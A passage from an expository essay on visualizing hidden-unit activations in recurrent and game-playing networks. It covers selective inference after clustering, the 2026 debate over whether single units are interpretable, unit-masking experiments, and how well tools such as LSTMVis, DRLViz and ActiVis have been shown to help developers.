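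An ordinary significance test would not show that this split is artificial. With 200 values, the t statistic would be about 19, and anything above 2 usually counts as significant. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues ran almost the same experiment in *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022). They drew 200 values from one normal distribution, used an algorithm to divide them into two clusters and applied a t-test. Over 2,000 repetitions, the p-values were far too small.

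A lasso is less extreme because it depends on many units at once. Suppose 128 units are independent and the lasso splits 525 steps in half along an equal mixture of all of them. Each unit's average would differ between the two halves by only about 0.14 standard deviations, but a t-test at the 5% level would still flag about 37% of the units, and the ranking would put the most extreme ones at the top of the screen. Correlation between consecutive steps makes false alarms even more likely.

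Statisticians have developed tests that account for the clustering. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, compare the observed difference between cluster centres only with differences that would have led the algorithm to the same clusters. In one of their examples, the centres of two clusters were 4 apart, and the algorithm found the same clusters at any gap of at least 2.8. The test therefore measures how unusual a gap of 4 is among gaps of at least 2.8. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, extended this to one variable at a time, which a developer ranking units would need.

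These tests don't work well for lasso selections. They require rerunning the clustering on altered data, and nobody can reliably redraw a freehand outline thousands of times. They also assume that the observations are independent, which successive hidden states are not.

Another test by Hivert and colleagues, which checks whether a variable's values form a continuum or separate peaks, is easier to adapt. However the group was selected, the developer can plot a histogram of each unit's values. A flag unit should have two peaks, one for "off" and one for "on", while the normally distributed unit has only one. The histogram should cover many episodes, because a slowly drifting unit can also stay near two values during a single episode.

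### Checking a lassoed group

As with row orders, the developer can first rerun t-SNE with other random seeds and perplexities to see whether the selected dots stay together. But a group that stays together isn't necessarily real. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On a single round cloud of random points, the maps were almost identical from run to run, but they all showed the same false dense and sparse areas, which came from chance variation in that one sample.

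Nylund and colleagues therefore changed the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points. They then aligned the maps and took each point's median position. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on standard quality scores. Adding more noise, or leaving points out, made the maps worse at preserving local relationships, which the lasso depends on. The researchers also drew an ellipse around each point's average position to show how far it moved between runs. In a tool like DRLViz, a developer could use such ellipses to see when dots at the edge of a lasso don't clearly belong to the group.

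New episodes provide a stronger check, but the developer must choose the new steps carefully. Gao and colleagues show that splitting the data doesn't remove the circularity if the same measurements are used to assign the new points to clusters and then to compare those clusters. Lassoing a similar-looking group in a second episode and ranking the units again would therefore still be circular.

The developer can turn the selected group into a condition that doesn't mention activations, such as "before the green armour comes into view". They can then use the simulator's records to find the matching steps in new episodes and check whether the unit's activation still differs at those steps. Each episode should count as one observation, because its steps are not independent. If a unit is equally likely to be higher before or after the armour appears, the chance that it is higher before in all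 ten new episodes is 1 in 1,024. Some units may simply change as an episode goes on, so it is best to compare the same time step between episodes where the armour appears early and episodes where it appears late.

The simulator's labels are useful on the original map too, because t-SNE did not use them. If nearly all the selected steps have an item in view and few of the others do, that is independent evidence that the group reflects a real state. But labels also tend to stay the same for many steps, so they can overlap with a cluster by chance. To estimate how often this happens, the developer can shift the label's timeline by a random number of steps, wrap the end around to the beginning, measure the overlap again and repeat this many times. If the match is not due to chance, the original overlap should be clearly higher than the shifted ones.

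### A shared map for many episodes: VISITOR

Comparing groups across episodes is difficult if every episode has its own map, because t-SNE may place the same kind of hidden state in a different position each time. *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that projects states from all the episodes, agents and training checkpoints into one shared UMAP map. A state that recurs in another episode should therefore appear in about the same place. These positions are still subject to the errors that Nylund and colleagues found in UMAP.

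Lines connect successive states, so the developer can follow an episode across the map. VISITOR suggests groups using ST-DBSCAN, an algorithm that clusters points by both position and time. The developer can name these groups, and the names carry over to the other views. Using time makes the phases of an episode easy to find, but it also favours runs of consecutive steps, so a suggested group is weak evidence that the agent was in a distinct internal state.

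VISITOR can also show two maps side by side, one of what the agent observes and one of the network's activations. Selecting states on either map highlights the same moments on the other, which can reveal patterns that a lasso on a single map can't. If two clearly different situations share one region of the activation map, the network may not distinguish between them. If a group appears only on the activation map, it is less likely to be just a copy of the input.

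Metz and colleagues evaluated the tool with eight experts in two rounds, using three Atari games. In the first round, six experts often neglected the map because they found it hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming. They relied more on the reward curve and pictures of individual game states. Metz and colleagues then added the side-by-side maps and a simplified view that highlights where episodes diverge. Two of the original experts and two new ones tried the revised version and rated the simplified view 5.5 out of 7 on average.

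The map was most useful in *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface to refill its oxygen. Five experts compared checkpoints from different stages of training, and all five noticed that the agent had learned to refill. Two spotted this first on the map, where a distinctive pattern had appeared. Height on the map roughly matched the submarine's height in the game, and horizontal position was strongly correlated with the network's estimate of future reward. These matches link the pattern to the game and to the network's estimates, although the submarine's height is also visible in the game image. Only two of the five worked out that the agent had to collect divers before it could refill.

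## Does a single row mean anything, and does the network use it?

Sorting, brushing and enlarging rows helps a developer only if single units are worth looking at. A row's activity may not match anything a person could name, or it may match something perfectly but have no effect on the network's output.

### Single units in text and in music

Strobelt and colleagues rarely found readable units in text or DNA sequences but found several in chord sequences. Besides the unit for I–V–vi–IV, one followed the I–vi–IV–V progression, known from 1950s pop music, and another followed the opening of Pachelbel's Canon. They attributed the difference to the chords' more regular long-term structure. A song repeats its progression many times, so tracking it helps a network predict almost every chord, whereas few properties of a news article stay useful for that long.

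A word can change a unit by too little to matter, so the number of units it changes may not show how widely a network spreads information. Ming and colleagues saw that a typical word changes almost every unit and took this as a sign that text networks spread information widely. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, a word probably changed most of the 1,300 units too, yet masking one of them nearly halved accuracy on certain sentences.

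### Why units might mix concepts

The standard explanation for unreadable units is superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has units, and it can do so by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of a unit of its own. Suppose a network has two units and three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
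| Health pack | 1 | 0 |
| Wall | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Enemy | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two units' values by that concept's row in the table and adds the results. When only a health pack is present, "health pack" scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so a layer that discards negative values keeps only "health pack". When a health pack and a wall are both present, the values add up to (0.5, 0.87) and each of the two concepts scores only 0.5. The scheme works well if the concepts seldom occur together.

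A developer could still work out these two rows from a heat map, but with thousands of concepts in a few hundred units, each row would respond to a long list of unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the single unit "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the same view that each unit contributes to several features and that its contribution depends on the context. This is why many tools for language models show learned features instead of units.

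### The challenge of 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* directly challenged the standard view. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish that view. A well-known early example was a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of a language model's units interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

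Cammarata now blames the networks' design and weak tools for much of the apparent mixing. Almost no units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the units were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one unit for many kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, those units should have combined unrelated concepts.

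For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each unit has two "poles", the positive and negative signs of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many of the remaining mixtures seem to have grown from a single starting point. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

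Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. Counting poles also makes units look simpler than their rows. If a unit responds to walls when positive and to enemies when negative, each pole has a single meaning, but a developer would see both colours in one row.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero at each pass through the network, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each unit. Using these descriptions, another model predicted with 95%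 accuracy whether a unit would be active in a passage. This task is fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. For example, the description "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones, even if the unit is just as active for Utah.

In a harder test of the descriptions, Tigges and colleagues removed a unit and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. They concede that some units mix unrelated concepts.

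### When a unit is active and what it adds

An activation matrix shows when a unit is active but not how its activity affects the rest of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that this omission partly explains the apparent mixing. Each unit in a transformer's feed-forward block has a fixed output vector. At each token, the network multiplies this vector by the unit's activation and adds the result to the token's vector. Shone and Dunlap decoded the output vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, then tested their interpretations by switching units off or moving their outputs to other layers.

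They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The only thing these inputs have in common is the name John, which the unit adds to the output in both cases. An automatic description of when the unit is active did not mention John.

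The 1% figure depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy measurements at some token positions corrupt the averages used to build the lens, so the lens may mislabel some outputs. A unit can also contribute different concepts in different contexts without ever contributing two at once, so the figure doesn't mean that 99% of units have a single meaning.

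For a game-playing agent, the equivalent of the output vector is the weights from a unit to the actions and to the next hidden state. DRLViz doesn't draw these weights. DynamicsExplorer's contribution scores cover the weights to the actions, but for principal components instead of units.

### Readable units, but too many of them

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides further support for single units. The study found that feed-forward units describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and that about 100 units were enough to control a grammar task.

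*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) raised an objection. It used the 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many feed-forward units 23 open models needed to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, single-path models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

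These counts measure how many units matter, not what each one means, so they don't contradict the claim that most units have one main function. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of Cammarata's 90% figure. The counts may matter more to someone designing a display. At one pixel per row, 286,000 units for a single token would fill about 265 screens, each 1,080 pixels high. Even perfectly readable rows would be useless without a way to select among them.

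### From feed-forward units to recurrent memories

None of these results concerns the hidden state of a recurrent network. The difference is important because a recurrent hidden state has a fixed number of units to hold everything the network will use later, while a feed-forward unit computes a value at one position and adds its vector.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a similar distinction between parts of the transformer. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds to, because the need for compression is much greater there. Linsefors thinks the feed-forward units are less likely to mix concepts, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. By this reasoning, a recurrent hidden state is also likely to mix concepts, because it too carries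 information from one computation to the next.

Single units may still be meaningful in recurrent networks, for two reasons. An LSTM or GRU applies its gates and tanh to each unit separately, which gives single units a special status that the components of a residual stream largely lack. Linsefors also expects compression only in networks that are close to full capacity. The DRLViz agent had 128 units for a task with four items, so it may have been well below capacity. Its flag units are therefore plausible even if the standard view is right about language models. The LSTMs that Strobelt and colleagues trained on text were probably closer to capacity. Evidence from recurrent networks is still the best guide to how they work, and in those networks readable units appear mostly where there are a few long-lasting facts to track.

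### Switching units off

A readable row can still be a speedometer needle. DRLIVE's changes to the input test what a unit responds to, and masking tests what depends on the unit. The developer multiplies the hidden state, unit by unit, by a list m of ones (keep) and zeros (remove):

h′(t) = m ⊙ h(t).

The network then chooses its action from h′(t) instead of h(t). Its weights stay the same, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it.

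Jaunet and colleagues built an interactive essay for exploring this by hand, using a *Doom* agent that has only 32 units and must collect items in a fixed order. A network's designer may give it more memory than the task requires. If an agent can do the task without some of its units, a smaller memory might be enough, and would save training time and energy. Deciding which units to remove is difficult because there are about 4.3 billion possible masks, of which 32 cover one unit and 496 cover two.

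The developer also has to decide where the mask applies. In the toy network from the beginning, the event unit drives the echo unit one step later. If the mask removes the event unit only from the output calculation, the echo unit still reaches −0.96 at step 3. If it also removes the event unit from the state that the network carries to the next step, the echo unit stays at zero, and any change in behaviour could come from the loss of either row. Redrawing the matrix after masking would show that the echo row is also zero.

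### Half a memory

Jaunet and colleagues also tried masking on the 512-unit agent from the survival task. They ranked its units by ACTIVATION, which adds up each unit's absolute values over an episode, and kept only the top half. They averaged the results over 100 episodes:

| Average per episode | All 512 units | Top 256 units |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 503.98 | 493.92 |
| Health packs collected | 37.56 | 37.88 |
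| Poison vials collected | 4.28 | 4.66 |
| Health | 81.47 | 81.61 |

The agent survived almost as long with half its memory, and Jaunet and colleagues suggest that at least 256 of its units are not essential. The result fits what the experts saw in the 128-unit agent, where many rows were mostly inactive and some nearly duplicated each other.

The loss may be slightly larger than it looks. Episodes last at most 525 steps, so the full agent fell 21 steps short on average and the masked agent 31. The masked agent also picked up 11% more poison per step. But the difference could be chance, since the table doesn't show how much the episodes varied. If the agents that died did so at step 300 on average, the full agent would have died in about 9 of 100 episodes and the masked one in 14, and two identical agents could easily differ by that much.

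The experiment is good evidence of redundancy but does not validate the ranking. To test the ranking, Jaunet and colleagues would have needed to mask other halves of the memory too. If an agent with a random 256 units survived for 490 steps, choosing the most active units would have had almost no benefit. If the bottom half also did well, the agent might store what it needs twice, or the task might need very little memory. Only a clear failure with both the random and bottom halves would show that ACTIVATION finds the units that matter.

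Another reason to expect the top half to do well is that ACTIVATION puts the units closest to zero at the bottom, and setting a value of 0.02 to zero hardly changes it. The same applies to the 92.2% of activations that Tigges and colleagues removed, but they chose the weakest ones afresh at each pass. ACTIVATION chooses once for the whole episode, so it can discard a unit that is strong only briefly. A unit that acts as a flag, at 0.9 for 20 steps and at zero otherwise, scores 18. A unit that stays at 0.05 for all 525 steps scores 26 and ranks higher, although it may do nothing.

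Another useful comparison would be an agent with no memory. Setting the whole hidden state to zero just before each update would leave the GRU with only the current image. If that agent also survived for about 490 steps, the survival task would be a poor test of memory, whichever units the developer kept. Jaunet and colleagues describe this task as easier than collecting four items in order, and they did not report the same experiment on the harder task.

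### How masking can mislead

Masking can make an important unit look useless if another unit does the same job. Expert 1's two flag units both turned blue just before the agent collected the health pack and stayed blue afterwards. Suppose, with the signs flipped for simplicity, that each goes to 0.9 and that the agent heads for the soul-sphere whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Masking either unit alone leaves a sum of 0.9, so the agent still goes, and a developer who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The agent stops going only when both are masked, which brings the sum to zero.

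Such backup units are probably common. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, although those units generally represented concepts related to the fact. One remedy is to mask groups of units with similar rows. Ordering the rows by similarity would help, since it places likely backups next to each other.

The opposite error is to attribute damage to the loss of a unit's information when the mask itself caused it. Masking sets the unit to zero, and zero may itself carry information. The unit that Expert 3 first took for a green-armour flag is near zero when the agent has seen neither armour, so masking it sends the rest of the network the signal for having seen none. If another unit normally stays between 0.6 and 0.8, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. If the agent then runs in circles,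 the cause may be that unfamiliar state rather than the missing information.

Replacing the unit's value with its average is not always better. A flag that is at 0 half the time and at 0.9 the other half averages 0.45, a value it never takes. A value the same unit took in another episode is a more natural replacement. Copying the "collected" value into an episode where the agent has not collected the health pack also gives a sharper test. If the unit is the flag, the agent should go for the soul-sphere too early.

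Even a well-designed intervention needs a comparison. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem. Even causal analyses, which intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

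A developer who masks 128 units one at a time and accepts results at the 5% level should expect about six units to seem important by chance. It helps to predict the specific failure beforehand, then repeat the test on new episodes and on other units with similar activity. The masked and unmasked agents should also start from the same positions, so that differences between mazes don't hide the effect.

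### What agents remember: POPGym Arcade

Masking tests the effect of a unit. Researchers can also test what the whole agent gains from remembering by comparing tasks that differ only in whether memory is necessary. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) provides ten simple games for this comparison, with variants of each. Each game has one version that shows everything the agent needs on the screen and another that hides part of it. In *Breakout*, for example, the ball disappears in the second version.

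Two measures use J, the average total reward that an agent earns:

- The Observability Gap is J with memory on the full version minus J with memory on the hidden version.
- The Memory Bias is J with memory on the full version minus J without memory on the full version.

Suppose two agents both score 0.50 on the hidden version. On the full version, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.55, while an agent without memory scores 0.90. The first agent has a gap of 0.30, so it loses a lot when it has to remember. The second has a gap of only 0.05, but its bias is −0.35, compared with −0.10 for the first. Adding memory hurt the second agent more even when there was nothing to remember, either by making the network harder to train or by interfering in some other way. The score of 0.50 alone doesn't show this difference. In two of the games, Wang and colleagues found that larger memories tended to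 narrow the gap but worsen the bias.

They also measure which past moments affect the agent now. For each earlier screen o(t), they calculate how strongly small changes to its pixels would alter the agent's current estimates of future reward. Dividing by the total over all screens gives the share of each moment:

δ(t) = size of the effect of o(t) / sum of the sizes for all screens so far.

If three screens have effects of 1, 1 and 2, their shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues call the average of these shares over many episodes the recall density. Averaging avoids judging an agent by one well-chosen example.

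On the full versions, the current screen contains everything relevant, so nearly all of the recall density should fall in the last third of the episode. Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including a standard GRU, and found that the density was spread over the whole episode for every kind of memory and every task. The agents' reward estimates depended on old screens that were irrelevant to the reward.

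This makes a row that passes the masking test harder to interpret. A unit may hold a clear fact from 100 steps ago, and masking it may change the agent's behaviour, even though the fact is irrelevant to the task. In that case, the network uses the unit but would perform better without it. Developers can use twins to detect such units. For example, if the display of the four-item task listed the items already collected, the agent would no longer need flags for them. A developer could train a second agent on that version and check whether the flag units still appear.

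A developer could use the recall density to choose which columns of the heat map to examine. The density doesn't identify the units that carry the old information, but the developer could then mask the rows that changed in those columns.

Wang and colleagues also show that unfamiliar situations can contaminate the agent's memory and disturb its choices long afterward. They created these situations through the game, not by masking units, but masking can create unfamiliar hidden states too. So a developer who masks a unit for one step and sees the agent fail 50 steps later can't conclude that the agent needed that unit's information for 50 steps.

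## Do these tools help model developers?

A developer who finds a flag unit, masks it and sees the agent fail has learned something about the network but has not improved the agent. To do that, the developer has to work out what to change. The tool has helped with the improvement only if a video or a few plain plots would not have led to the same change.

### Five kinds of evidence

Evaluations of these tools offer evidence of very different strength:

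| Evidence | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinions | Do people like the tool? | All three DRLViz experts were positive about it |
| Reported insights | Do people see patterns they can describe? | The LSTMVis team found units that follow chord progressions |
| Insights confirmed outside the tool | Are the patterns real? | The LSTMVis team separated noun and verb phrases with PCA |
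| Improved models | Does acting on an insight work? | Accuracy on Yelp reviews rose after a user of RNNVis balanced the data |
| Gains over a simpler method | Would people have done as well without the tool? | One group uses the tool, another uses plain plots |

Expert opinions are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can mislead. An expert who has just spent an hour with a tool's designers may praise it out of politeness, or may sincerely like a display that suggests false conclusions.

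Developers can also draw the wrong conclusion when a model improves. For example, a developer might decide that a unit tracks poison, add episodes with more poison and train the agent for another 10,000 steps. The agent may improve even if the unit tracks something else, because any extra training might have helped. To check, the developer would have to give a second copy of the agent 10,000 steps of ordinary training and compare the two.

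### The public release of LSTMVis

Strobelt and colleagues put LSTMVis online in June 2016 and kept developing it in response to comments. They followed advice from Shneiderman and Catherine Plaisant to study visualization tools over long periods and with many users. Their website offered the source code, a video and a demo with example data, and they advertised it on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News.

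About 5,600 people visited the site in the first week. After 300 days, it had about 19,500 page views, around 400 programmers had starred the code on GitHub, and more than 95 had forked it (made a copy to modify). Only 10% of visitors tried the demo.

These figures measure interest rather than use, since a star takes one click and a programmer can fork a project without loading a network into it. Strobelt and colleagues also read them as a sign of interest, calling it "great" in their summary and later "reasonable" for such a specialized audience.

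The release was more useful for improving the tool than for evaluating it. Visitors asked for annotation tracks and for the network's top predictions at each word, and the team added both. Other comments suggested that people misunderstood a second, redundant marking for active units, so the team removed it. The genomics researcher who used LSTMVis to debug a network had heard of it through the release.

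The demo could also have hosted an experiment. Its URLs stored each full selection so that users could share their findings. The team could have given half the visitors the complete tool and the other half a plain line plot, then set both groups the same puzzle. If 10% of the first week's visitors tried the demo, that would have been about 560 people, far more than any expert study of these tools could recruit.

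### Declined loans

One of the tool's independent users was a team that studies business processes. In *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016) treated the steps of a business process as words and each complete case as a sentence, then trained LSTMs to predict the next step. One dataset covers 13,087 loan applications at a Dutch financial institution.

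In LSTMVis, the team selected the event "declined" followed by the marker for the end of a case. The matches contained the same two events, sometimes with another event between them. One unit was active throughout, and the team concluded that it appears to represent the end of a declined application. Other units seemed to represent other events, or the sequence in which the bank accepts an application, finalizes it and selects an offer.

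This is useful evidence that LSTMVis works for people who did not build it, on data its designers had not planned for. It offers only modest insight into the network, because a unit that simply reacts to "declined" and whose activation fades over a few steps would produce the same matches. Evermann and colleagues did not mask the unit, and they do not report changing the network because of what they found.

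They also examined a small network, with 16 dimensions instead of their standard 125. In their tests, the smaller size lowered accuracy on the loan data by 4 percentage points when they counted only completed steps, and by 9 when they included all events. A smaller network is easier to read, but it may not store information the same way as one a company would use.

The same paper contains a simpler check that requires no activations. Evermann and colleagues let a network generate its own loan applications by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. They tried two ways of choosing the next event, and compared the results with the real log:

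| | Real log | Sampling according to probability | Always taking the most probable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in events | 13 | 12 | 21 |
| Maximum length, in events | 96 | 56 | 194 |
| Replay fitness | 0.586 | 0.582 | 0.350 |

Replay fitness measures how well a process model extracted from the real log can reproduce a set of cases. Sampling produced realistic applications, while always taking the most probable event produced long, repetitive ones. The team then used sampling to predict how unfinished cases would continue. The simple check therefore helped the team make a decision, while the search for units did not. The check cannot locate information inside the network, but a developer who wants good predictions may not need it to.

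### ActiVis at Facebook

If a company runs a tool on its own platform, developers can use it in their daily work. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed one such tool, *ActiVis*, over 12 months with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. A developer adds three function calls to a model's training code. Anyone who then trains that model on the company's platform gets a link to the display.

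ActiVis draws a matrix of activations with no time axis. The columns are units, and each row is a single example or the average of a group, such as all questions that begin with "What is". It also shows a t-SNE projection of the examples next to the matrix. The designers added the projection after researchers warned that averages and other summaries could be misleading.

With a deployed tool, developers don't have to export and convert their data, as they do with most research tools. Deployment also indicates that the company considered the tool worth running. However, Kahng and colleagues give no figures for how many people used it or how often.

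The evaluation consisted of three 60-minute sessions. Each began with 20 minutes of questions about the participant's work, followed by an introduction to the tool. The participants, called Bob, Dave and Carol in the paper, then explored their own text classifiers. Bob and Dave liked being able to check a model against test sentences they knew well. Bob also noticed that certain words produced strong activations, while others he had expected to matter produced little activation.

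Carol noticed that some texts with very different content had similar activations, and that some units were never active. She guessed that changing the training settings would improve the model, and decided to do so. Kahng and colleagues don't report the result.

Kahng and colleagues describe an improved model in a usage scenario, but not in any of the three sessions. In the scenario, a research scientist called Alice sees that many units are inactive, trains new models with fewer units and finds that some perform better. Kahng and colleagues based this on conversations with several teams about how they might use ActiVis. They also planned a long-term study of its effect on Facebook's work, which would have been much better evidence.

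Users found inactive units in several of these evaluations. The genomics researcher saw them in LSTMVis, Carol saw them in ActiVis, and the DRLViz experts saw many rows that were mostly grey. Removing inactive units can save memory and computing time, but finding them doesn't require an interactive display. After every training run, a short script can count the units whose activations stay below 0.01 across a dataset.

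### Fixing the overshooting ball

DynamicsExplorer has the clearest practical success. To see how their maze-solving network would handle friction levels not used in training, He and colleagues grouped the ball's routes in 120 test episodes by similarity. They drew each group as a coloured region on the maze, and a linked plot showed each group's friction, distance, number of frames and speed.

One group of runs stood out because the ball had travelled a long way in few frames, overshooting a gate. Friction in these runs was low, as the network's developer would have expected, but most also began in the top right corner of the maze. This surprised the developer, who had assumed the starting position would make no difference.

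He and colleagues therefore continued training with the ball always starting in the top right corner, and after 300 steps the overshooting had disappeared from the tests. Continuing with random starting positions instead took around 10,000 steps to achieve the same result.

If random starts put the ball in that corner one time in 12, random training would take about 3,600 steps to include 300 steps of practice from the corner, which would explain part of the saving. The rest could come from chance, since He and colleagues don't report how much the results varied over repeated runs, or from the other starting positions interfering with the correction. They also tested the repair only in simulation, although the network is meant to control a real robot, and they used the same starting positions and friction levels that had revealed the fault.

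Still, unlike most of these evaluations, the experiment includes a measured comparison with what a developer would otherwise have done, though it compares two training schedules, not two tools. The team found the essential information, the starting position, in the view of ball trajectories, not in the activation heat map. A table of the 12 starting positions against the 10 levels of friction, marking the runs in which the ball overshot, would probably have been enough to show it.

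He and colleagues examined the activations before retraining the network, when they compared an overshooting run with a successful one, and again afterwards. They explained the difference between the two runs by a single extra tilt of the maze, which is visible in the record of actions. Neither comparison determined how they retrained the network. The heat map has therefore helped to describe this failure but not to fix it. He and colleagues hope that developers will be able to correct such faults by adjusting the hidden state directly.

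### Comprehension scores for ELIA

User studies of language-model tools can have larger samples when participants don't have to be experts. Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA, which adds machine-written explanations to its displays, with 18 computer science undergraduates. Most were novices or had some experience with language models. Each spent about an hour with the tool, rated its three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions on each.

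Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system helped less experienced people keep up.

The data can't support that conclusion. With 18 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have mattered a good deal. Almost everyone also scored close to the maximum, which left little room for differences to show. The questions may have been easy. A group that saw the same displays without the written explanations would have helped to settle this, but Eidt and Feldhus report none. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context.

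The ratings are more informative because they compare displays within the same tool. The PCA plot received a median of 5 out of 5 for clarity. The heat map of how input tokens influence output tokens received a median of 3 for ease of use, the lowest in the study, and participants found it confusing. Like an activation matrix, the heat map is a large grid of coloured cells, although it shows influence rather than activations. Developers who work with such grids every day may find them easier to use than undergraduates seeing one for the first time.

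### One success is not an average

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), Subramonyam and Hullman examined 52 papers on visualization for machine learning, including those on LSTMVis, RNNVis, ActiVis, DRLIVE and DRLViz. They chose papers that explained how a person using the tool could change a model, its data or its training. They then recorded the evidence each paper offered.

All 52 papers contain a case study, and 34 report users' opinions. In 27, someone acted on an insight, and in 15 of those the person was an expert. Only eight papers measure how well people performed with the tool, and only 19 describe or measure what an action did to the model or its training, so most do not show the promised result.

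A case study shows that a tool seemed helpful at least once. To show that it generally helps, researchers would need many cases and a comparison with what experts do without it.

The difference matters because designers choose which cases to publish. If a useless tool has a 10% chance of seeming helpful in any one scenario, a team that tries 20 scenarios has an 88% chance of finding at least one apparent success to write about. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally don't say how their examples were chosen. They name the LSTMVis paper as an exception because its designers mentioned exploring many possibilities first.

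Testing on familiar data creates a similar problem. Many teams use datasets that researchers already know well and count it as a success when a known pattern appears, as with LSTMVis's parenthesis network. This is a sensible first test, since a tool that misses a known pattern is no use. But designers can keep adjusting a display until it shows the expected pattern, and the resulting tool may work for little else. The risk is greater when a team consults the same few experts during design and evaluation, as the DRLViz team did with one of its three experts.

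Later papers can then generalize from these examples. The DRLIVE paper, quoted by Subramonyam and Hullman, cites earlier work as evidence that interpreting networks with visual analytics has had "great success", but that evidence is largely case studies.

The review has limits. Its two authors divided the papers between them, so most papers had only one reviewer. They sampled 52 of the 76 papers that met their criteria, and their search ended in 2022, before most of the tools for large language models appeared. They also counted only what the papers report, so the review would miss any benefit to developers that nobody has measured.

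### Trusting the picture too much

A tool could do harm by making developers confident about things that aren't true. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this by planting faults in a census dataset, training models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and asking 11 data scientists to examine the models. Six used a model whose workings can be plotted one input at a time. The other five used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

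| Issue | How it appeared in the task | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | A question about using a model of 1994 data today | 10 of 11 |
| Difficulty of debugging from a few cases | A request for improvements based on explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
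| Arbitrary categories | Working hours cut into four uneven groups | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |

The question about outdated data hardly depends on the displays, but the debugging task did, because the tools produced the explanations. Most participants identified the issue in that task. But for the four faults planted in the data, participants succeeded in only 11 of 44 attempts (25%), even though the questions directed them to the affected inputs.

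Kaur and colleagues found that few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a printed tutorial. Many trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available and produced visualizations. Participants leaned towards deploying a model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

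Kaur et al. (2024) cite several further studies in which practitioners or ordinary users misused interpretability tools, trusted them too much or misjudged the model despite the extra information.

Neither of the tools in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study displays activations, so the study's numbers don't apply to tools that do. The study also had no group working without a tool, and such a group might have found even fewer faults. But people can make the same kinds of mistakes with activation viewers. A chart of age against income has labels that a data scientist can check against common sense, and four people noticed the spike at 38. The rows of an activation matrix have no labels, so the developer has to supply the meaning. However, people who use LSTMVis or DRLViz tend to know their networks very well, and experience gave participants in the 2020 study some protection against mistakes.

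### The defence of exploratory tools

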